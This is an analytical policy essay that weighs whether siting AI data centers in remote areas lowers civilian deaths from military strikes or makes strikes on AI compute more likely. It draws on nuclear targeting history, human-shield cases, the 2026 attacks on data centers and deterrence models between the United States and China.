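The highest estimate is about 23 times the one from September. Part of the increase came from assuming an attack that would do serious military damage. The rest came from assumptions about fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion near the ground lifts into the air and the wind carries away. Warheads bursting on the surface could cause four times as many fallout deaths as warheads bursting higher up. For one attack, casualties were three times as high with typical March winds as with June winds. Halving the protection that shelters gave raised deaths by more than 50 percent. If these effects simply multiplied, they could change the estimate eighteenfold with the same number of warheads.

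The Pentagon's analysts also assumed that people would stay in shelters for 30 days. They left out later cancers and the breakdown of food supplies and medical care, so the revised figures may still have been too low. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* concluded that even a "limited" attack that made military sense would kill people on a scale the United States had never experienced.

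A government that wants a limited military option has a reason to choose assumptions that make the option look limited. When a low casualty estimate accompanies a plan to attack, the estimate may have encouraged the plan, or the government may have estimated low because it already wanted to attack. The same uncertainty applies to a casualty estimate for a strike on a single building.

The threat of retaliation is one reason silos are a bad guide to how leaders treat targets in thinly populated areas. Another is that Soviet leaders could not have attacked the silos without killing many people, even though few lived nearby. In winds of 20 miles an hour, fallout from an attack on the 150 silos at one base in Missouri could have killed people indoors as far away as the Illinois–Indiana border. In winds of 60 miles an hour, it could have reached Virginia.

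The threat of retaliation was also very strong. More than 200 of the missiles would have survived the heaviest strike on the silos that the Pentagon calculated, along with submarines at sea and bombers in the air. This made C so large in the first section's inequality that kD hardly mattered. Remote siting did spare people from blast. The Pentagon calculated that a one-megaton warhead on a base near a populated area would kill 50,000 to 100,000 people by blast alone.

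### Low-yield nuclear weapons

More accurate missiles later made a low toll more realistic. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so a warhead with a thousandth of the yield can destroy the same silo if it lands about ten times closer. A small warhead can also destroy the silo while bursting high enough to lift little soil, which greatly reduces fallout.

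In a 2009 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American attack on China's 20 silos for long-range missiles. The simulated attack killed millions of people with high-yield warheads and fewer than a thousand with low-yield ones. They wanted the United States to keep low-yield weapons because an enemy losing a conventional war might use nuclear weapons first, and might not believe that an American president would respond by killing millions.

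Their critics feared that a president who could attack with so little harm might be tempted to do it. The two positions are hard to separate, since a threat becomes more believable only if carrying it out becomes more likely. Critics also noted that a country under attack can't tell how powerful a warhead is until it explodes, so it might respond as if it were a large one. That danger is part of C and doesn't shrink with the yield.

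The United States put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine missiles around the start of 2020 and has not fired one. A few years without use are weak evidence, because no country has used a nuclear weapon of any size in war since 1945. The argument about low-yield weapons is plausible, and people on both sides of the policy debate support it, but there are no cases to test it on.

### Targets among civilians

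If expected civilian deaths hold attackers back, placing civilians beside a target should prevent some attacks. Many armed groups live and store weapons in populated areas, which may be evidence that it does, though not proof. Fighters who live among civilians are also harder to identify, so they may survive for that reason rather than because attackers want to spare their neighbors.

An attack is less popular when it might kill civilians. In an experiment in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Americans read about planned drone strikes on insurgent bases in Yemen. Some read that commanders were confident of avoiding civilian casualties, and others that commanders could not be sure all the victims would be fighters. In some versions the insurgents had attacked the United States, and in others they threatened only Yemen. Doubt about whether civilians would die reduced support considerably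 more than the absence of a threat to the United States did.

Two events in the war against the Islamic State suggest that commanders sometimes act on such doubts. In August 2016 the group's last fighters left the Syrian town of Manbij in a long convoy with civilians in the vehicles. The coalition could see the civilians from the air and let the convoy go. Only weeks earlier, it had mistakenly bombed villagers at nearby Tokhar because it had not recognized them as civilians. The presence of civilians can restrain an attacker only if the attacker knows they are there.

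Knowing that civilians are likely to die does not always stop a state from striking. In November 2006 Israel phoned a militant commander in Jabaliya, in Gaza, to warn him that it was about to bomb his house. Hundreds of Palestinians crowded in and around the building, and Israel called off the strike. Nizar Rayan, a Hamas leader who had encouraged people to act as human shields in this way, stayed at home with his family when war broke out two years later. On January 1, 2009, an Israeli bomb killed him, his four wives and several of his children. Israel had more to gain from this strike, which killed a senior enemy in wartime, than from demolishing a house in 2006.

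Whose lives are at risk also matters. In May 1995, after NATO bombed an ammunition depot in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces seized more than 300 United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped bombing. At the end of August, when the hostages were free and the UN had moved its most exposed troops to safety, NATO began an air campaign that lasted about three weeks. NATO also had more reason to attack by then, because the Serbs had carried out the massacre at Srebrenica and a shell had killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. But governments that would not risk their own peacekeepers might have given much less weight to Serb civilians. France's refusal to bomb the Belgrade bridge four years later suggests that the risk to enemy civilians can sometimes prevent an attack too.

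Dramatic successes and failures are more likely to become famous, as these cases did. Nobody has a list of all the targets that had civilians beside them, with a record of which ones the attacker spared. The cases support the claim that some attackers hold back because of expected deaths and strike once the civilians have gone, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Whether shielding saves lives depends on that frequency. If the presence of civilians raises the toll of a strike from five deaths to 50, it reduces expected deaths only when it prevents more than nine strikes in ten.

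## What remote siting does to the expected death toll

An attack on a data center can kill staff on shift, construction workers, people who live or work nearby and, if the campus has its own power plant, the plant's workers. It can also cause indirect harm by cutting off the center's services. Building a data center in a remote area takes neighbors out of danger, but it does not protect the staff, and it can bring large construction crews to a place where almost nobody lived.

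### Who is on the site

Finished data centers employ few people for their size. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists limited job creation among the reasons some communities object to them. Construction takes many more workers. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, calls data centers "labor-intensive to construct". Neither remark includes a head count, but together they suggest that a remote campus has the most civilians on site during construction.

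Estimating casualties from floor space can give too high a figure for a data center, because few people work there for its size. Martin puts the historical average size of a data center at about 100,000 square feet. If 20 people work in such a building, it holds 0.2 people per 1,000 square feet. An analyst who assumed the density of an ordinary office, 4 people per 1,000 square feet, would estimate 400 people inside. In a city, an analyst is more likely to underestimate the number, because counting only the data center's technicians leaves out everyone else in the building.

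The size of a construction crew is harder to estimate because it changes from month to month. An empty field can become a workplace for hundreds of people even within the usual 90-day limit on the age of American analysts' images. If a campus is built in stages, crews may also work beside finished halls for years, so an attacker cannot assume they have left once the campus opens.

Some campuses will include power plants. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, describe a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station built for AI. The station's workers would add to the death toll only if the attack reached them. Destroying a station that supplies only the campus would not cut off power to homes or hospitals, but destroying one that also supplies a town could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

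The Utah campus would cover 40,000 acres, or about 62 square miles, so an explosion at one end would not hurt anyone at the other. A single strike on a very large campus would therefore endanger fewer people than its total workforce. A crew of 4,000 might have only a few hundred people near any one building.

Developers plan to put 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, but even these may be near people. A rural data center can stand at the edge of a small town, and developers who want cheap energy have no reason to keep a safe distance from the neighbors. The immediate death toll depends on how many people are within reach of the explosion, and a county's population is a poor guide to that number.

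### Three sites compared

The following example compares an attack on a data center that occupies part of a city office building with attacks on a finished remote campus and on a remote campus under construction. All head counts are assumptions meant to be plausible for one large building, and none describes a real site.

The example also assumes that:

- the attack seriously damages one building, or one part of the construction site;
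- between 5 and 25 percent of the people in that building or part of the site die;
- between 1 and 5 percent of the people close by, in the street or in neighboring buildings, die;
- nobody receives a warning, and everyone present is a civilian;
- later deaths from smoke or lost services do not count.

By day, the city building holds 20 data center workers and 400 other people, with 500 more close by. At night it holds 5 data center workers and 15 cleaners, guards and others, with 100 people close by. The daytime toll is between (420 × 0.05) + (500 × 0.01) = 26 and (420 × 0.25) + (500 × 0.05) = 130. The same calculation gives the other rows.

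| Site and time | People in the damaged area | People close by | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| City building, working day | 420 | 500 | 26–130 |
| City building, night | 20 | 100 | 2–10 |
| Finished remote campus, working day | 60 | 0 | 3–15 |
| Finished remote campus, night | 20 | 0 | 1–5 |
| Remote campus under construction, working day | 1,000 | 0 | 50–250 |
| Remote campus under construction, night | 20 | 0 | 1–5 |

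Moving the data center from the city to a finished remote campus cuts the daytime toll by almost nine-tenths but only halves the nighttime toll, which was already low. In the first section's inequality, the move changes a leader's decision over a range of strike values that is 23k to 115k wide by day, depending on how deadly the attack is, but only k to 5k wide at night. For an attacker who can choose the hour, the two sites would differ much less than their daytime populations suggest.

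This result depends on the neighborhood. If the city building is among apartment blocks, with 1,000 people asleep nearby instead of 100, the nighttime toll rises to between 11 and 55. Remote siting would then save 10 to 50 lives in a night attack. A downtown office district and a residential street can therefore offer quite different amounts of protection, and a map that shows only population per square mile may not distinguish them.

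The campus under construction has the highest daytime toll of the three, nearly twice that of the city building. Its toll exceeds the city building's when more than 520 builders are in the damaged area. Moving a project out of the city could therefore put more people at risk for a year or two, and would reduce the risk only after the crews had left.

Construction workers may also be there at night. A night shift of 300 in the damaged area would raise the toll from 1–5 deaths to 15–75. If the crew slept in temporary housing beside the site, some would be in danger even when no one was working. A power plant with 20 workers would add 1–5 deaths if the same attack damaged it as badly as the data center.

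The least certain assumption is the share of people who die. It changes every toll in the table fivefold, but it doesn't change the ratios between the sites as long as it is the same at each one. The share may differ between sites because, for example, builders working in the open have less protection than technicians behind thick walls, which would make the construction site look even worse.

An expected toll of one means that many such attacks would kill nobody and a few would kill several people.

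### The attacks of 2026

At least 27 attacks on data centers had taken place in the year's conflicts by October 17, 2026, an estimate that *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (Conflict and Environment Observatory, 2026) calls conservative.

Casualty reports exist for only some of the attacks. Middle East Eye's *Iran says will hit economic targets in the region* (2026) gives the toll for Tehran. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes Kyiv data center twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026) give the tolls for Kyiv. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) covers Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow.

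| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran | Two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain | None mentioned |
| March 11 | United States or Israel | Bank Sepah building in Tehran | Unspecified number of employees killed |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup data center in a Kyiv business center | 4 killed, 7 injured |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova data center in a Kyiv office building | No figure |
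| September 27 | Russia | Unnamed data center in Kyiv | 3 injured |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex data center in Sasovo | None |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex data center in the Kaluga region | No figure |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex data center near Vladimir | No figure |

People may have been hurt even where the table has no figure, because early reports concentrated on damage and outages. October 9 is the day Yandex announced the strike. In the following week, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. This is the closest real case to the construction site in the example, but Martin mentions it only for its effect on Russian computing.

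Remote siting could prevent casualties among people who are near a data center but don't work there. Three of the four people killed in the September 25 strike on a data center in Kyiv were in a parking lot outside the building. Datagroup, the telecommunications company that owned the data center, said that none of its employees had been injured. One of the injured was a child. Two days later, another strike injured three people, two of them children.

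Bystanders are also at risk when an attack misses. According to Fortune (2026), the Amazon facility in Bahrain was damaged after a drone landed nearby. If the drone was meant for the data center, anyone standing where it landed would have been in more danger than the staff. On an isolated campus, a miss would be more likely to hit empty ground.

The reported dead in Tehran were employees. Sources disagree about what the building was, though a bank can have all three of the facilities they describe at one address. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a data center holding salary records for Iran's armed forces. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls it a digital security center, and IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls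 it a branch.

The missile struck in the early hours, when an office would normally be nearly empty, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the bank was "full of employees" working ahead of the Iranian New Year, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026). Araghchi had a reason to stress the harm to civilians, and these reports gave no death toll. If a large night shift was at work, a planner who relied on ordinary nighttime occupancy would have badly underestimated the casualties. Locating the building in the desert instead of Tehran would not have protected those employees.

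### Restraint in wars already under way

Russia's strikes in Kyiv show that civilians nearby do not always protect a data center. Four people died at the Datagroup site, and Russia hit another office building the next day and another data center the day after that. By the later strikes, its commanders knew that people were dying around these buildings, whatever they had expected before the first one.

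We can't tell from the strikes how little weight Russia gave those deaths, because we don't know how much it expected to gain. Russia's defense ministry said that the data centers processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukrainian officials reported no signs of damage to military communications, which would mean a smaller gain, though they had good reason to play the damage down. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the ministry then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". The joke suggests that the government was not embarrassed by the effect on civilians.

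Ukraine's attack on Sasovo is harder to interpret. It happened overnight and injured nobody, which is consistent with trying to spare civilians, but attackers have other reasons to strike at night. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), the data center was inside a machine-tool factory, so Ukraine may also have wanted to damage the factory. The site's location in a town did not prevent the attack.

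Iran's behavior after the Tehran strike suggests that a city also protects a building less when the attacker warns people away, because the warning reduces the expected death toll even if the building stays where it is. Iran's military threatened American and Israeli banks across the region and told people to stay at least a kilometer from them. HSBC closed all its branches in Qatar, and Citi asked employees in Dubai to leave their offices.

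Warning people before a strike is particularly easy when the target is a data center, because the target can't leave. Shaldan al-Najjar, by contrast, escaped with his neighbors when Israel warned them in 2014. A data center's owners could use the time to copy data elsewhere, but that would matter much less to an attacker mainly interested in the building and its chips. If leaders can empty a city block before they bomb it, the people who usually work there do little to deter them. A warning may also do harm by itself, since Iran closed banks in Qatar without hitting them.

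All the attacks in the table took place in wars that were already under way. By March 1 the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other for years. The governments involved had already accepted many of the consequences counted in C, such as retaliation, broken relations and the risk of a wider war, and one more strike added little to them. A state considering bombing a rival's data center in peacetime would face all those consequences at once, so none of these cases shows what it would do, whether the data center was in a city or a desert.

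A recent case outside a war was the attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18, which Lithuanian officials linked to Russia. CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely after Starlink satellite equipment than the data center itself. This is only one case, and the link to Russia is an accusation, but a small, deniable fire is closer to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect than anything that happened in Kyiv.

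Most of the world's more than 12,000 data centers are in countries at peace, so the fact that only a few dozen came under attack is not a sign of restraint.

### Smoke and pollution

A fire at a data center may harm people after the explosion. CEOBS warns that communities near data centers face new pollution risks that are not yet well understood, and notes that coverage of this year's attacks has focused on lost services. It doesn't estimate deaths from smoke, and the number of attacks is not enough to infer them.

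Data centers typically contain electronics, emergency power equipment and industrial-scale backup generators that need fuel, so an attack on one could produce a different kind of smoke from an ordinary office fire. The materials that burn will vary from site to site. People's exposure to the smoke would depend on the wind, how long the fire lasted and whether they stayed indoors, and any illness might appear long after news coverage had ended.

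Remote siting probably reduces the total harm from smoke, because smoke thins out as it travels and fewer people live downwind of a remote site. It would do less for the staff, the construction crew and the firefighters, who would all be close to the fire. A very large campus might also have more to burn than a few floors of an office building. Nobody can currently put a number on the overall reduction.

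The specialists who add toxic plumes to American casualty estimates could include one for a chemical plant if they knew what the plant contained. For data centers, they would need the kind of research that CEOBS is asking for. Until that research exists, estimates for data centers will probably leave out the effects of smoke.

### The services that fail

Remote siting does least to reduce the harm from lost services, because an outage affects the same users wherever the building stands. The fire in Sasovo injured nobody, but the outages reached people across Russia. Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal (Antoniuk 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the strikes on the other two sites, Martin reports, Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around.

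Most of these problems are inconvenient, but some can be dangerous. In Kyiv, an attack on September 23 caused internet problems for around 100,000 households, and Ukraine's foreign minister said the strikes had disrupted air-raid warnings on mobile phones. Someone who doesn't get a warning may stay in bed instead of going to a shelter. If a missile then kills them, the attack on the data center contributed to their death, but a count of that attack's casualties probably won't include them.

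It is often difficult to establish that a strike caused an outage. CSIS reports that the attack on the Bank Sepah building disrupted pay for Iran's armed forces and that online banking was down afterward. But IranWire notes that problems with online services and cash machines had begun the day before, and that damage to one location would not normally disable a whole banking network. If the cause of a banking failure is disputed on the day it happens, a reliable figure for deaths that follow weeks later is unlikely.

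These deaths could still matter, as a rough calculation shows. If a data center's failure affected 10 million people and raised each person's risk of dying by one in a million, the expected toll would be 10. That would add little to the daytime toll of up to 130 at the city building in the example, but it would be a large part of the total at the finished remote campus, where the attack itself would kill at most 15 people on average.

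| Worst daytime case | Deaths from the attack | Deaths from lost services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City building | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Finished remote campus | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The added risk is a hypothetical figure. The true one could be zero for a center that stores holiday photographs, or far higher for one that hospitals need. Remote siting reduces the deaths that planners count but not the ones they usually leave out. In this example, the standard casualty estimate would include 93 percent of the expected deaths at the city site but only 60 percent at the remote one.

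Good backups would save more of these people than remote siting would. If a hospital's records are kept in two places far apart, it doesn't much matter whether either place is rural. Datagroup's services kept running from other sites after the September 25 attack, and Yandex moved some of its work to undamaged facilities. Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data held only at two of the damaged facilities, but by then most customers had resumed operations elsewhere from backups or copies.

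*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a data center without regard to backups. But backups reduce the civilian harm an attacker can foresee. On this reading, a company that backs up its customers' data makes a strike on its data center easier to justify legally, because the expected harm falls while the military advantage stays the same.

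Indirect harm may not restrain the attacker. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the strikes as part of a campaign to undermine Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. Vogt and Kollars make a similar point about Iran, which could use a single attack to punish both American companies and the regional organizations that stored data with them. For an attacker with this aim, disruption belongs in B, the benefit of the strike, even if some of the deaths it causes still count against the strike. An attacker may therefore be more tempted to hit a data center if millions of people depend on it.

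According to Brookings, developers can train AI models almost anywhere, but running them for users works better close to those users because answers arrive faster. If developers follow that logic, they will train models in remote areas and keep many everyday services near cities. An attack on a remote data center used only for training would then kill few people on the spot and interrupt few services.

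Many campuses won't fit that description. Two of the Yandex sites supported both AI and everyday cloud services, and a campus built for training can later run models for customers. As hospitals, banks and emergency services come to rely on AI, more people could suffer when a remote campus fails. Someone estimating the toll of an attack would need to know what the computers were being used for at the time, which is harder to tell from overhead images than whether construction workers are on site.

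## Whether remote siting makes strikes on AI compute more likely

A leader who is reluctant to kill civilians has less reason to spare a data center in the desert than one in a city. How much this raises the chance of a strike depends on the leader's other reasons for not attacking.

### Sites that are easier to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues list remote siting among the measures that "curb unintended escalation and limit collateral damage" when states threaten each other's AI projects, but they don't say it would prevent attacks. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, because rivals could not stop a bid for dominance by a project they couldn't sabotage. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By the same reasoning, putting a data center in a city would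 weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) much as a bunker would, if the risk to civilians kept attackers away.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article on artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists remote siting among the steps for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, because a rival could then sabotage the sites with "less loss of life and lower escalation risk". The other steps also make sabotage easier or more likely. They include stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, making China more worried about the race, and drawing up war plans in advance. For people who would rather see the United States race, Delaney suggests hardened data centers, training spread over many sites, and a promise of severe retaliation, but not remote siting.

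Nobody appears to have developed the opposing argument, that remote siting invites attacks by making the threat easier to carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues come close when they warn that an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". But they object to a visible bid for dominance and don't discuss the absence of civilians nearby. Anyone making the argument has to borrow it from critics of drones and low-yield nuclear weapons, who feared that leaders would use less deadly weapons more readily.

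Supporters of MAIM could reply that they want the threat to be easy to carry out. A government that believes its rival would bomb a dangerous AI project may not start one, which would remove the reason for a strike. Suppose a government with city data centers has a 50 percent chance of racing for superintelligence, and its rival has a 20 percent chance of striking if it does. The overall chance of a strike is 10 percent. If remote siting raises the rival's chance of striking in a race to 40 percent, strikes become less likely overall only if the chance of a race falls below 25 percent.

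Remote siting could make strikes easier to order long before it persuades anyone to slow AI development. In the United States, as Delaney notes, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI development, and they may not consider Chinese targeting when they choose a site. A threat also has no effect on a government that thinks its rival is bluffing.

### The range for a single strike

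In the first section's inequality, a leader strikes when pB > C + kD, where pB is the expected benefit, D is the number of civilian deaths expected, k is the weight the leader gives each death, and C is every other drawback. The previous section's worst daytime tolls were 130 deaths for a city building and 15 for a finished remote campus. With those tolls, location changes the decision only when pB is more than C + 15k but no more than C + 130k, in which case the leader strikes the remote campus but would not strike the city building.

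The table uses units in which k equals 1, so the leader dreads a cost of 100 as much as 100 foreign civilian deaths. The values of C are invented.

| Opponent | C | Expected benefit at which only the remote site gets hit | City threshold ÷ remote threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state already at war with the attacker | 10 | 25 to 140 | 5.6 |
| A weak state, in peacetime | 100 | 115 to 230 | 2 |
| A nuclear-armed rival, in peacetime | 10,000 | 10,015 to 10,130 | 1.01 |

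The range is 115 units wide in every row, but it matters less when C is larger. A leader at war would need almost six times as much benefit to justify hitting the city building as the remote one. A leader facing a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime would need about 1 percent more, and nobody can estimate the benefit of bombing an AI project that precisely. If the expected benefit were equally likely to be anything from zero to 20,000, it would have about a 0.6 percent chance of falling within the range. The smaller nighttime tolls from the previous section narrow the range to five units, or 50 if the city building stands among apartment blocks.

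Small changes in p, the chance of success, can easily affect the leader's decision more than the presence of neighbors does. Suppose that C is 10,000 and that a successful strike is worth 20,100 to the leader. With a 50 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is 10,050, so the leader would hit the remote site but not the city one. At 51 percent it is 10,251, and the leader would be willing to hit either. At 49 percent it is 9,849, and the leader would hit neither. If a desert campus is even slightly easier to find, identify or hit, that could raise the chance of an attack more than the absence of bystanders does.

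Remote sites can also be more valuable targets. A campus the size of the one proposed in rural Utah would not fit in a city, and gathering more chips in one place raises B, the attacker's benefit if a strike succeeds. A state could lower B by dividing the same chips among several remote sites.

### A campaign against dozens of targets

Destroying one data center would barely slow a superpower's AI development. In a 2026 online post, a researcher modeled how long missile strikes on AI compute would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. A serious attack would have to hit several dozen targets, including chip factories as well as data centers. None of the modeled campaigns launched in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

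The delay is short because states keep adding compute. On current trends, each year's new chips exceed the previous year's, so even losing 90 percent of its existing compute soon matters little to a country. The government under attack can also take over most of the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI company. In the model, this nearly canceled the effect of a combined strike on data centers and chip factories. After some weaker attacks on the chip supply alone, the leading company ended up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

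An attacker can cause a longer delay by starting earlier or by continuing to strike. Starting earlier could mean bombing chip factories years in advance, but few leaders would start a war over a technology that had not yet been shown to be dangerous. The most effective campaign in the model destroyed 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever came online each month.

These results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and software progress. They also assume that the country under attack keeps building at its planned pace. If private investors refused to fund data centers that were being bombed, the delay could be longer. The finding that a single wave of strikes delays the race but does not end it is more reliable than the three-year figure, because it assumes only that the defender is willing to rebuild.

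If the campaign hits 40 data centers, and each strike kills as many people as in the single-site example, the totals are as follows.

| Where the 40 data centers are | Deaths by day | Deaths at night |
|---|---|---|
| City buildings | 1,040–5,200 | 80–400 |
| Finished remote campuses | 120–600 | 40–200 |
| Remote campuses under construction | 2,000–10,000 | 40–200 |

If the strikes came by day, moving all 40 data centers from cities to finished remote campuses would save between 920 and 4,600 lives. These totals assume one strike on one building at each site. An attacker might have to hit several halls on a large campus, which would raise the toll. A campaign that kept destroying new data centers would also keep hitting places where construction crews were still working or had been.

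The larger toll makes location matter to leaders who would have ignored it for a single strike. For example, a leader might value each year of delay at 1,000 units, put the chance of success at 80 percent, and face other costs of 500. Three years of delay would then have an expected benefit of 2,400, or 1,900 after those costs. If one strike could achieve that delay, a toll of 130 in a city would not deter the leader. If it took 40 strikes, the city toll of 5,200 would deter the leader, but the remote toll of 600 would not.

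The size of the benefit matters just as much. The next table keeps the same leader and the worst daytime tolls and varies only what the campaign achieves, with a permanent stop valued at 20,000 units.

| Result if the campaign succeeds | pB | pB − C | 40 city sites (kD = 5,200) | 40 remote sites (kD' = 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 800 | 300 | No strike | No strike |
| Three-year delay | 2,400 | 1,900 | No strike | Strike |
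| Permanent stop | 16,000 | 15,500 | Strike | Strike |

The location of data centers is more likely to influence a leader who expects bombing to delay a rival's AI project by a few years than one who expects it to end the project permanently. The first has to weigh the delay against civilian deaths, while the second would strike whether the data centers were in remote or populated areas. If governments come to accept that strikes only delay AI projects, they will probably order fewer strikes, but location will affect more of the close decisions that remain.

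Remote siting reduces expected deaths by less if the targets include chip factories, because moving data centers does not protect factory workers. Suppose ten of the 40 targets are factories, each with 2,000 workers in the damaged area at any hour. If between 5 and 25 percent of these workers die, the factories account for 1,000 to 5,000 deaths. The daytime total would be 1,780–8,900 with the 30 data centers in cities and 1,090–5,450 with them on remote campuses. Remote siting then cuts deaths by about two-fifths, compared with nearly nine-tenths when all the targets are data centers.

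### The restraints that stay in place

A state that attacks a data center risks retaliation wherever the data center is. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even riskier.

Striking the homeland of a nuclear power would also break a taboo. Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and governments treat training an AI model as normal but firing missiles at a data center as "beyond the pale".

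Leaders may also doubt that a strike would work. The owners can rebuild or move the training elsewhere, and a determined state could spread it over many places or put it underground.

A leader may also not know when to strike. AI projects advance by small steps, none of which obviously justifies a war, whereas nuclear missiles in flight are an unmistakable signal. A rival might also expect to steal the finished model or catch up within months, and both are less risky than bombing.

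Delaney gives rough odds for several of these doubts, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and a 60 percent chance that, if China expected this, it would carry out sabotage that delayed the United States by at least six months. Together, these imply a 42 percent chance of sabotage. Delaney also estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, which puts the chance that MAIM works as intended at about 25 percent.

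The chance of a missile strike is much lower than 42 percent. Delaney ranks China's options from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage, assassinating researchers, conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones. Remote siting matters mainly for the missiles, and perhaps for a bomb planted by saboteurs. These odds are one researcher's judgment, but they suggest that most attempts to stop a rival's AI project would not involve attacks that endanger a neighborhood.

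### The United States and China

American analysts have begun to openly discuss missile strikes on Chinese data centers. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Its summary recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also suggests preparing to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first.

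Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, also considered attacking the data centers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", while cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

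Stokes was not recommending that the United States bomb China now. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez, the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called the idea reckless because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. This risk of war belongs in C, and it would be the same if every Chinese data center were in the Gobi Desert.

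The CNAS summary also gives reasons to doubt that the benefit would be large enough to justify such a risk. To make its country dominant, a government with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. AGI is also a less central goal for China's AI developers than for Silicon Valley's. If it arrives gradually and out of sight, American leaders may not know that China has it until it is too late for a preventive strike.

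The three-year delay in the earlier example had an expected benefit of 2,400, far below C, which might be 10,000 against a nuclear-armed rival. A leader who valued time more highly might still consider the campaign. With C at 10,000, placing the 40 sites in cities would deter strikes that remote siting would not if the leader valued each year of delay at between about 4,400 and 6,300 units. That range is much wider than for a single strike, but it assumes that C is no higher for bombing 40 sites on a rival's home soil than for bombing one. If C rose as fast as the death toll, location would again change the benefit needed to justify the strikes by only about 1 percent.

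An attack would also be easier for the United States than for China. In the model of missile strikes, China has less than a seventh of the world's AI compute, so the United States would have fewer targets to destroy. China would have to hit more targets with a military less able to operate far from home. Any attack on chip production would also hurt China's own AI projects, which rely on imported chips. If remote siting ever tips one country's decision to strike the other's data centers, that country is more likely to be the United States.

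### Fewer deaths and a greater risk of war

Civilian deaths could matter more between nuclear powers if each death increased the pressure to retaliate. Fear of retaliation is part of k, and Delaney presumably has it in mind when saying that remote sites carry less risk of escalation. Suppose a strike that kills 130 people in a city has a 3 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, and a strike that kills 15 on a remote campus has a 2 percent chance. Some leaders would accept a 2 percent risk but not a 3 percent risk, so they would attack only the remote site.

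Under these assumptions, remote siting can reduce the number of people killed by strikes and still make nuclear war more likely. Each strike kills 15 people instead of 130, so strikes would have to become almost nine times as likely before they killed more people on average. They can't become that much more likely if the chance of a strike on the city site was already above 12 percent. But the chance that a strike leads to war falls only from 3 percent to 2 percent, so the overall risk of war rises if strikes become more than one and a half times as likely.

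| How much more likely strikes become | Expected deaths from the strikes | Overall risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | Fall | Falls |
| Between 1.5 and 8.7 times | Fall | Rises |
| More than 8.7 times | Rise | Rises |

The middle row gives the strongest case against remote siting. A nuclear war might kill ten million people, so a 2 percent chance of one is equivalent to 200,000 expected deaths, far more than the toll at the data center. The percentages are invented, and the result would change if escalation depended mostly on the number of dead. But escalation probably depends at least as much on a foreign missile having landed on home soil, in which case empty surroundings would do little to calm the attacked state. Critics of remote siting therefore have a stronger argument in the chance of war than in the number of technicians and neighbors killed.

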